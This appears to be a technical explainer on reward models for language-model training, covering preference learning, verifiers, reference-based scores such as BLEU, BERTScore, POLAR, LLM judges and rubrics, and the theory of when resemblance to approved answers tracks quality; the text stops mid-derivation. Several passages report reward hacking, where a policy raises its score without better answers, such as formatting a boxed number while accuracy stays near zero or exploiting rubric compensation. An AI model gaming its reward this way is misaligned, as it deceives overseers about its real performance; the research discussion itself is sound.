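# Do reward models that score resemblance to expert-approved answers measure answer quality?

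## What a reward model is and what counts as a good answer

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number representing how good the answer is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use that number to train another model or to pick the best of several answers. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A language model is trained with a reward only after it has learned to predict the next word across a vast body of text and then to imitate worked examples of questions and answers.

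Developers use a program instead of a person because there are too many answers for people to score. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a training run of 10,400 steps with 512 answers at each step, or about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 44 working years. DeepSeek scored that run with fixed rules, but the volume would be the same problem in a run that relies on human taste.

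In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues faced the same problem earlier, with simulated robots and Atari games instead of text. Their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they called direct human feedback on that scale "prohibitively expensive". So they had contractors compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, which usually took three to five seconds per pair. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and a model fitted to their choices supplied the reward for the rest.

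### Learning a score from comparisons

OpenAI applied the method to general requests with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and many later training recipes follow the same basic steps. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors wrote example answers for the policy to imitate and ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

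These contractors were only loosely "experts". OpenAI's screening test measured their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their skill at spotting harmful text, but not their knowledge of medicine, law or any other subject. OpenAI did tell them to skip questions beyond their competence.

The reward model itself starts out as a language model. Engineers remove the last layer, which produces words, and attach one that produces a number. Training then adjusts the numbers to fit the comparisons, under a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

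P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater would choose A 82% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice, which is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce that penalty, which widens the gap in A's favor if the rater chose A and narrows it, much more strongly, if the rater chose B.

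Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves a reward model's predictions unchanged. Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. OpenAI therefore had to choose a zero point for InstructGPT's reward model, and chose the average score of the answers its contractors had written.

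In the reinforcement learning that follows, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Most training recipes also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy diverges from its starting model, because the scores become unreliable on text unlike what the reward model was trained on.

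### What the score picks up

The training penalty depends only on a prompt, two texts and a label showing which text the rater preferred. It includes no separate check of facts or arithmetic. If the rater prefers answer A and misses a wrong date in it, training still raises A's score. Accuracy can still affect the score if the rater notices errors, or if the reward model uses facts it learned in pretraining that help predict raters' choices.

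Even a careful rater's mark carries little information about truth. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong. The mark also doesn't record why the rater chose that answer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity among the things raters weigh, and a single choice combines them all.

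The reward model therefore learns whatever distinguished approved answers from rejected ones. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, catalogs features that separate the two groups in preference data. Among mathematics questions, the phrase "let me help you solve" had an odds ratio of 22.7 in favor of the chosen answer, and "step by step" had one of 3.75. Mismatched parentheses also favored the chosen answer, at 3.34, though they don't make mathematics better. Another item in the catalog, the names of the Harry Potter school houses, looks like annotation noise from a single topic. A given reward model need not rely on any of these features, but one that relies on regularities like the first three predicts the labels better, which lowers its training penalty.

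The cause is easier to guess in an example from InstructGPT. When the model was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by a list of factors such as the cannonball's density, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. OpenAI's researchers had told their contractors to reward humility about one's knowledge. They suspected that the contractors had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to reward it too.

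More data would not fix this sort of error. Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random mistakes average out over thousands of comparisons, but the method is designed to learn preferences that raters share, including a preference for hedging.

### Verifiers

For some questions, developers can replace the learned score with a verifier, a fixed test of whether an answer is right. Lambert gives two simple examples. If the question asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a program extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with 77. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, regardless of how well the working reads. If the question asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs a unit test, which checks the code's output against three known values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to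 Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, games with a winner, and factual questions that can be checked against a database.

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero this way, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its answers. DeepSeek had no such test for writing and open-ended questions. For these, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a helpfulness reward model, used to train the later R1 model and itself trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model judged the pairs in place of a human rater, and the chosen and rejected answers were of comparable length so that the score would not simply favor long ones. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only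 in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage.

A verifier confirms only what it tests. Lambert's three Fibonacci checks cover the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a function would pass if it returned 0, 1 and 55 for those and nonsense for every other number. Comparing final numbers also accepts a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. Developers often add a reward for format, as DeepSeek did for placing the reasoning between designated tags. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how that can go wrong when a policy cannot yet solve the problems but can still put a number in a box. The format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero.

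### Correct, preferred, useful

People who call an answer good may mean that it is correct, that experts who read it prefer it, or that it helps the person who asked. An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another, and studies of reward models usually measure only one.

An answer is correct if its claims and final answer are true. Studies measure correctness with mathematics problems that have known solutions, code that has tests, and factual questions that have documented answers. Preference studies show readers two answers and record which one they pick. This was the main measure for InstructGPT, but it is noisy, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

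Many studies of reward models report pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the labels. What this measures depends on where the labels came from. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built their benchmark from two datasets, one of human preferences and another of verifiably correct and incorrect answers. High accuracy on the human preferences does not guarantee high accuracy on the verifiable answers.

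Usefulness is the hardest to study, because researchers have to observe people using the answers. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) reports an experiment in which 126 participants worked through 300 multi-step questions with the help of plans written by language models. The experiment produced 4,388 records of people carrying out a plan and 5,584 comparisons between plans. Participants did about as well with plans they disliked as with plans they liked. Brevity and similarity to the wording of the question were strongly linked to preference but did not predict which plans helped. Reward models did not predict this accurately either. The result may not carry over to other kinds of request, such as a request for a poem, where liking the answer is most of the point. Still, it is direct evidence that readers can misjudge what will help them.

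InstructGPT's raters had not written most of the prompts, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that a rater could misunderstand what a prompt's author wanted.

True answers can also be useless. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined several training methods meant to reduce false claims. One of them, FactGRPO, rewards claims supported by evidence and gives relevance very little weight, so an irrelevant true statement receives as much reward as one that answers the question. The reward rose with the number of these irrelevant claims. Answer quality therefore has to include both correctness and usefulness to the person asking.

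The reward model's score measures none of the three directly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) formally distinguish the true reward, which nobody can compute, from a learned proxy, which training raises. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) criticize practitioners for treating a rising score as proof of a better model when nothing in the procedure ties the score to the later evaluation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises never evaluating a policy only with the reward model used to train it, and recommends fresh human comparisons, a different reward model or factual checks.

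### Is the score only a measure of looks?

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the skeptical view. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, he called the reward model "just a vibe check" and its score "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans". The Decoder reported that he drew a comparison with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players by training on games won and lost. Had DeepMind used human feedback instead, people would have compared board positions, about 100,000 of these comparisons would have been used to train a reward model, and the program would have learned to produce positions that look good to people, which is different from learning to win.

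Part of Karpathy's remark is now out of date. He also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards on a language model in an open domain at scale. Within half a year DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning results, but they came from mathematics, code and other tasks with verifiers. Karpathy's examples included summarizing an article and telling a joke, and neither has an answer key. The Decoder later judged that Karpathy still considered the underlying problem unsolved.

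The opposing view starts from the fact that approved answers share more than style. If a question has one right answer, the answers that competent people approve will tend to contain it, so a score that rises with resemblance to them will tend to rise with correctness. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) builds on this by giving the scorer an expert-written answer to consult for every prompt. Lambert objects to dismissing preference training as "just style", arguing that style is closely tied to the information itself. He also concedes that many developers have raised chat scores while their models got worse at mathematics or code.

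InstructGPT also gives this side some support. After training on contractors' preferences, it made up facts less often than its predecessor, GPT-3, on tasks that supplied the source text. The contractors' instructions mentioned truthfulness, so in this case their labels reflected it.

There is also some evidence from inside reward models, though it is thin. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests one with the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" scored highest. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowered the score at first, but it then partly recovered. The false additions "GA", which moves the city to the American state of Georgia, and "also known as The City of Love" also lowered the score. A model that responded only to polish would probably have scored the two nicknames similarly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025)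 splits a reward model's internal activity into separate features and links some of those that go with human approval to factual accuracy and technical competence. However, a language model wrote the feature descriptions, and one of the examples, "structured, analytical content", could be responding to whether a calculation looks right rather than whether it is sound.

Both sides agree on how reward models are trained. They disagree about how much of the difference between approved and rejected answers is content, which probably varies with the question. The capital of Italy appears many times in a language model's training text, so a reward model built from that language model can probably recognize the correct answer. But when the rater cannot spot a mistake and the training text does not cover the fact, the reward model can only score features that a wrong answer can also have.

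## How a score for resemblance is computed

Scoring is easier when the scorer can compare an answer with an approved answer to the same question. A scorer with no knowledge of the subject can then detect a wrong date or dose because it differs from the one in the approved answer. How much that difference lowers the score depends on the developer's method of comparison, which can be anything from counting shared words to having a language model work through a checklist.

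The following example is constructed for illustration. Someone asks how long an adult should wait between doses of the painkiller paracetamol. The approved answer is "Adults should wait at least four hours between doses of paracetamol." There are three candidates:

- Wrong number: "Adults should wait at least two hours between doses of paracetamol."
- Short: "At least four hours."
- Paraphrase: "Leave at least four hours before taking another dose of paracetamol."

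Anyone who followed the answer with the wrong number could take a dangerous overdose. The short answer and the paraphrase both answer the question correctly.

### Word overlap

BLEU, a score that IBM researchers developed for testing machine translation, counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, gave the premise: the closer a machine translation is to professional human translations, the better it is. Translators write the references once, and after that scoring a new system takes seconds. In its usual form the score is:

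BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here p₁ is the share of the candidate's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word runs, and so on up to runs of four. Each run, called an n-gram, counts at most as often as it occurs in a reference, so repeating a matching phrase doesn't raise the score. BP is the brevity penalty, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r. Without it, a candidate could score well with only a few words that are likely to match.

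The approved answer has 11 words, and the wrong-number answer changes one of them. It still matches 10 of the 11 single words, 8 of the 10 pairs, 6 of the 9 triples and 4 of the 8 runs of four. The product of these four shares is 0.242, and its fourth root is 0.70. Everything in the four-word short answer matches, but its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 11/4), or 0.17.

| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
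|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrase | 6/11 | 4/10 | 2/9 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Short | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The dangerous answer scores much higher. BLEU penalizes the wrong number, but it would penalize a harmless change in the same place just as much. If the dangerous answer had contained the right number, written as "4" instead of "four", it would also have scored 0.70.

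ROUGE-L, a related score from summarization research, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. It ranks the candidates the same way, with scores of 0.91, 0.55 and 0.36.

BLEU was designed to score whole test sets rather than single answers. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, added up the matches over a whole test set before computing the score. They also applied the brevity penalty to the whole set, to allow individual sentences some freedom in length. They found that single-word matches tracked adequacy, roughly whether the right content came across, while longer matches tracked fluency. One wrong word in an otherwise perfect sentence is only a small error in adequacy or fluency.

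A reward has to score answers one at a time, which makes zeros a problem. The answer "Take the next dose no sooner than four hours after the last" is correct but shares no three-word run with the reference, so p₃ is zero, and so is the whole product. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as a training reward for general requests. They avoided this problem by smoothing, a small adjustment that keeps the shares above zero.

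They also used several references, and an n-gram can match any of them. This raises the scores of correct paraphrases, but it can also raise the scores of wrong answers. If another reference mentioned "one or two tablets", the word "two" in the wrong-number answer would match, and the answer's score would rise to about 0.72.

Facts can still affect the score when they appear as distinctive strings. Chang and colleagues describe a request for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response that people preferred scored 0.18 and the other scored 0.10. The matching strings included the correct figure, 6.1, and the labels for the two languages. The example doesn't show how much of the gap came from the figure rather than the labels.

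### Matching word vectors

Word-overlap scores give no credit for synonyms. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the reference "people like foreign cars". The word-overlap score BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", which matches the reference in meaning but shares fewer words with it.

BERTScore compares vectors instead. A language model such as BERT turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its context. Tokens used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. BERTScore pairs each reference token with the most similar token in the candidate and averages the similarities to get recall, R. Doing the same from the candidate's side gives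 precision, P:

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ)

P = (1/|x̂|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

The xᵢ are the reference's token vectors, the x̂ⱼ are the candidate's, and |x| and |x̂| are the numbers of tokens in the reference and the candidate. All vectors have length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity.

For the wrong-number answer, ten of the eleven reference words have an identical partner in an almost identical context. The best partner for "four" is probably "two", and their vectors are likely to be close because number words appear in the same kinds of sentence. Suppose the ten identical pairs each have a similarity of 0.98, and "four" and "two" have a similarity of 0.85. Recall is then 0.97. Even if the similarity between "four" and "two" were 0, recall would still be 0.89, because each word makes up only one eleventh of the average.

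The paraphrase does much better than under BLEU, because "dose" can match "doses" and "leave" can partly match "wait". But it would need an average similarity above 0.97 to score highest, which is unlikely for a sentence with a different structure. The short answer has high precision and low recall, because seven of the reference's words have no close match in it.

Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more. Each token's weight is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. A number that occurs in one reference out of a hundred gets a weight of 4.6, and a word that occurs in half of them gets 0.7. This makes both the dose and "paracetamol" count for more, but it doesn't move the vectors for "two" and "four" further apart. Their other adjustment rescales the scores against a baseline from random pairs of sentences, which makes them easier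 to read without changing any ranking.

### A discriminator of policies

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLAR, a reward model that learns to compare whole answers. Like the reward models in the previous section, POLAR is a language model with a final layer that outputs a number, but it also reads a reference answer along with the prompt and the candidate answer. It comes in versions with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters.

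Training has two stages. In the first, POLAR learns to recognize whether two answers came from the same policy. The researchers draw two answers, A₁ and A₂, from one language model and a third, B₁, from another, all to the same prompt p. A₁ acts as the reference, and the training penalty is:

L = −log σ( r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁) )

This is the Bradley–Terry penalty from the previous section, except that the answer labeled "preferred" is now the one from the same source as the reference, whatever its quality. No human judges anything at this stage, and either a weak or a strong model can supply the reference.

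In the second stage, one model writes three answers to a prompt and people rank them. The best answer, A, becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the runner-up, B, above the worst, C:

L = −log σ( r(p, A, B) − r(p, A, C) )

All three answers come from one model, so they probably share much of its style. To predict the ranking, POLAR has to use whatever the human rankers noticed, which may be a factual error or tone and length.

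Earlier methods such as Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning also used a discriminator as a reward, but trained it to tell a learner's behavior from an expert's on a single task. Dou and colleagues defend the more general version with a result about reinforcement learning under the usual penalty for diverging from the starting policy. In that setting, the reward and the best achievable policy determine each other:

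r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

Here π\*(y|x) is the probability that the best policy gives answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer has a high reward if the best policy would give it more often than the starting policy would. A scorer that can recognize the target policy's answers therefore has much of the information needed to compute a reward. But POLAR doesn't compute this ratio, and the argument assumes that the target policy's answers are good. If the target policy recommends two hours between doses, the formula rewards that answer whether or not it is correct.

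After the first stage alone, POLAR would probably favor the wrong-number answer, because nearly identical wording is strong evidence that two answers came from the same source. The changed number is some evidence that they didn't, since the same model would rarely give two different doses if it had learned the correct one. But wording is a clue in almost every training pair, and numbers are in only some. The outcome after the second stage is harder to predict, and depends on whether the people who ranked the answers caught errors of this kind.

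### A language model as judge

Another approach is to show the reference to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote two prompts that give the judge a reference and two candidate answers and ask it to choose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, not a human expert, wrote the reference for most of their test questions.

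The RefMatch prompt tells the judge to pick the candidate with "closer similarity to the reference". Before choosing, the judge must identify which parts of the reference are essential. Shared words and format don't count as similarity if the candidate fails to follow the instruction, and extra content counts against a candidate. The prompt does not mention factual accuracy.

In the RefEval prompt, Shi and colleagues tell the judge to pick the candidate that follows the instruction better, using the reference as an aid. They tell it to mark down factual errors, "especially with numbers", and to check the candidates' facts against the reference. They also ask it to favor brief answers unless the instruction calls for an explanation.

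A capable judge using RefEval would almost certainly reject the wrong-number answer, because the prompt directs it to look for that kind of error. The short answer and the paraphrase are close, and the preference for brevity may lead the judge to choose the short one. A capable judge using RefMatch would probably also reject the wrong number, but it would have to work out that the length of the gap is the essential part of the reference. A weaker judge might take the request for the most similar answer literally and choose the wrong-number answer, which differs from the reference by a single word. The error would also be harder to spot in an answer several paragraphs long.

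Both prompts present the reference as correct. If the reference had the wrong dose, a judge that followed either prompt would tend to prefer the answer with the wrong dose, unless it detected the error and ignored the reference.

A judge's choice can also depend on the order of the candidates, so Shi and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the accuracy. Each comparison produces a choice rather than a score, which suits training methods that learn from pairs. Other methods need a score for each answer. For these, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a variant in which the judge compares one answer with the reference and rates it from 1 to 10.

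### Adding up a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues were mainly interested in rubrics, which break the comparison into separate checks. A language model reads the reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question, each with a weight. An LLM judge then decides whether a candidate meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

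Each c is 1 if the candidate meets the criterion and 0 if not. The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. With only one criterion, such as a match with the known final answer, the formula becomes a verifier.

A rubric made this way still measures resemblance to the reference, but only in the respects that the criteria name. A useful fact that the reference leaves out is unlikely to become a criterion, so a candidate that includes it may gain nothing. A constructed rubric for the paracetamol question could look like this:

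| Criterion | Weight | Wrong number | Short | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the gap as four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes clear that the gap is a minimum | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the drug | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is a complete sentence | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.57 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

This time the wrong-number answer comes last, but adding one criterion can change that ranking. The rubric's author might add a sensible requirement that the answer say the advice is for adults, with a weight of 0.7. Only the wrong-number answer meets it. The scores become 0.67 for the wrong-number answer, 0.57 for the short answer and 0.77 for the paraphrase, so the answer with the wrong dose now scores higher than the short correct one.

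Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. To measure the effect, its researchers made single edits to a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

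Their remedy is to group related criteria and award a group's weight only if the answer meets all of them. If "four hours" and "a minimum" formed one group in the five-criterion rubric, the wrong-number answer's score would fall to 0.43 and the short answer's would stay at 0.57.

A rubric can also penalize specific errors, but systems calculate the penalty differently. Gunjal and colleagues word these criteria positively, for example "The response avoids misinformation", and give them a weight of 0.9. If the paracetamol rubric included a criterion like this about overdose, the short answer would again score higher than the answer with the wrong number, by 0.67 to 0.51. But an empty answer would score 0.23, because it contains no dangerous advice. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives credit for each error avoided. In the standard formula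 that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes, errors lower the total and avoiding them adds nothing, so an empty answer gets zero.

Some systems replace the judge's yes-or-no verdict with its confidence, measured as the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that criteria with equal weights then have unequal influence. A criterion's influence depends on the gap between the average score of answers that meet it and that of answers that don't. If the gap were 20 for "is a complete sentence" and 5 for "gives the right interval", the first criterion would count four times as much as the second.

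Equalizing the gaps made the rankings worse in a test with the language model Mistral-7B as judge. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion the same gap, and the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

### Scoring without a reference

The reward models in the previous section were trained on raters' comparisons. They receive only the prompt and one answer, with no approved answer for comparison, but their scores reflect how closely the answer resembles approved answers in general.

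The simplest case shows why. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector h, and the last layer computes the score as w · h, where w is a list of learned weights. Suppose training starts with w at zero and changes only that layer. For each comparison, the Bradley–Terry penalty moves w by a small multiple of h(approved) − h(rejected). After training, w is a sum of these differences, so the score of a new answer y to a prompt x is:

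r(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ [ h(approvedᵢ) · h(x, y) − h(rejectedᵢ) · h(x, y) ]

Each aᵢ is a positive number that reflects how much comparison i moved the weights. The products measure similarity between vectors, much as in BERTScore, but here each vector represents a whole answer. The score is therefore the new answer's similarity to all the approved answers in the training data minus its similarity to all the rejected ones, even though those answers were for other questions.

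Developers usually train the rest of the network as well. This changes the vectors during training, so the formula no longer gives the exact score, but the labels still move the score in the same direction.

As with the capital of Italy, such a model will probably give "two hours" a lower score only if its training text often gave the correct interval and its raters rejected answers with factual errors. Otherwise the answer with the wrong number scores about the same as a correct one in the same style. The short answer's score depends on whether raters tended to prefer brief or full replies.

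A score can also be computed without approved answers. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) have a language model read an answer and guess the instruction behind it, then measure the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. The wrong-number answer would score very well because it reveals the question perfectly, while "At least four hours" would score badly because it could answer almost anything. Averaged over 13 small models, the method picked the best of four answers 59.6% of the time in a test of staying on topic, but only 27.9% of the time in a test of factual accuracy, where picking at random would give 25%.

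## Theory: when resemblance to approved answers implies quality

Suppose every answer that experts approved was correct and well presented, and every answer they rejected was neither. A reward model could rank every approved answer above every rejected one by scoring correctness alone, presentation alone or any mixture of the two. Each version would also pass a test on new answers from the same source. Their rankings would differ only for answers that have one trait without the other, and the data contain none.

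Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists conditions that are sufficient to avoid it. One is that every combination of the traits that affect approval has some chance of appearing in the comparisons. Another is that no hidden factor influences both which answers a rater sees and which one they pick. The second condition could fail when medical experts write their own questions. They ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and also tend to like detailed answers, so their choices are a poor guide to what other people would prefer.

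A strong correlation between correctness and presentation harms reward models even when it is imperfect, as it usually is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each answer for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, then trained reward models on comparisons decided by this reward, with both ratings hidden. They varied how strongly the two traits correlated in the training data and measured pairwise accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

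| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the test has the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy when the test has a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test would show almost none of the problem. In the whole of UltraFeedback the correlation is 0.63.

When the data do not favor correctness, a reward model will probably rely on whatever is easiest to compute. Length and layout can be detected in any text, whereas checking a drug dose requires medical knowledge. Researchers call this causal confusion, meaning that the model relies on a feature that accompanies approval instead of the one that caused it.

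*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a reward model can rank test pairs accurately and still train a poor policy. The experiments used simulated robots whose true reward was known, and each reward model was trained on 52,326 comparisons. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth, and the reward model ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly. Most of the recorded attempts approached from the front, so moving the spoon closer to the mouth also meant moving it further back. The reward model had learned to reward moving it further back, and its score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the person's head. A policy trained on this score succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target.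 The reward model's test accuracy was 96.6%, but the policy trained on its score succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward.

The reward model scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the problem was the reward model, not the training algorithm. The robot results are only an analogy for chatbots, though, because these small reward models had nothing like the facts a language model learns in pretraining.

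### Resemblance to the experts' policy

The previous section gave a formula that Dou and colleagues used to justify POLAR, their reward model that compares an answer with a reference. It follows from the standard training objective in a few steps. For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sums run over all possible answers y, and π₀ is the starting policy. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. Now define a new policy that multiplies the starting probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

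π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective leaves β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π\*(y) ). The sum is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so π\* maximizes the objective. β log Z is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it does not affect their ranking.

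If we replace π\* with the experts' policy, the score becomes β log(expert policy / starting policy) plus a constant. A policy trained to the optimum then gives each answer, right or wrong, exactly as often as the experts do. This assumes that the score is exact and that the starting policy has some chance of giving every answer the experts give.

If developers keep this score but halve the penalty, the trained policy exaggerates the difference between the experts and the starting policy. If the starting policy is right half the time and the experts are right 80% of the time, the trained policy is right 94% of the time. But if the experts share a misconception and are right only 20% of the time, training lowers the policy's accuracy from 50% to 6%.

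Training that stops before the optimum is less predictable. In the paracetamol example, suppose that experts write full sentences 95% of the time and give the right interval 90% of the time. The starting policy does so 20% and 60% of the time, and in both cases the two traits are independent. With β = 1, and leaving out the constant, the scores are:

| Answer | From the form | From the interval | Score |
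|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence, right interval | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Full sentence, wrong interval | 1.6 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| Fragment, right interval | −2.8 | 0.4 | −2.4 |
| Fragment, wrong interval | −2.8 | −1.4 | −4.2 |

The wrong answer in a full sentence scores higher than the right answer in a fragment, even though the score exactly measures resemblance to experts who are usually right. This happens because the experts differ from the starting policy more in form than in content. Form also improves first. If the policy can adjust the two traits separately, the initial push on each is the score gap times p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that already have the trait. This is about 0.69 for full sentences and 0.43 for the right interval. The order can reverse if the starting policy already writes much as the experts do, because the ratio for form is then close to 1 and adds little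 to the score.

The formula also gives low scores to correct answers that experts seldom give. If the starting policy writes "wait 240 minutes" once in 100 answers and the experts write it once in 10,000, the score is log 0.01, or −4.6, which is lower than the score of a fragment with the wrong interval.

Some developers use this ratio directly as the score, training a language model so that β log(trained model / starting model) fits the raters' comparisons. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with ordinary reward models. In a small test, the approved answers expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the ordinary models still ranked every pair correctly, but the ratio models ranked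 only about 2% of pairs correctly. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of others that mean the same thing.

Razin and Lin's team also proved that ratio models do no better than chance on words absent from training, assuming that answers are one word long and that the models' internal vectors stay fixed during training. The weakness is specific to changes of wording, since ratio models trained on chat data did at least as well as ordinary ones on mathematics and code. The result does not apply directly to POLAR, because POLAR gets its score from a final layer, as ordinary reward models do.

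### Selecting the best of sixteen

A developer can also use a score without training on it, by drawing n answers and keeping the one that scores highest, which researchers call best-of-n. This case is simple enough to calculate. Let an answer's score be

S = aQ + bF

where Q is its quality and F is how closely its surface form matches the approved answers. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. The correlation between score and quality is then

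corr(S, Q) = (a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ)

The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If Q and F are jointly normal, the expected quality of the chosen answer is 1.77 times the correlation between them, in standard deviations above the mean quality.

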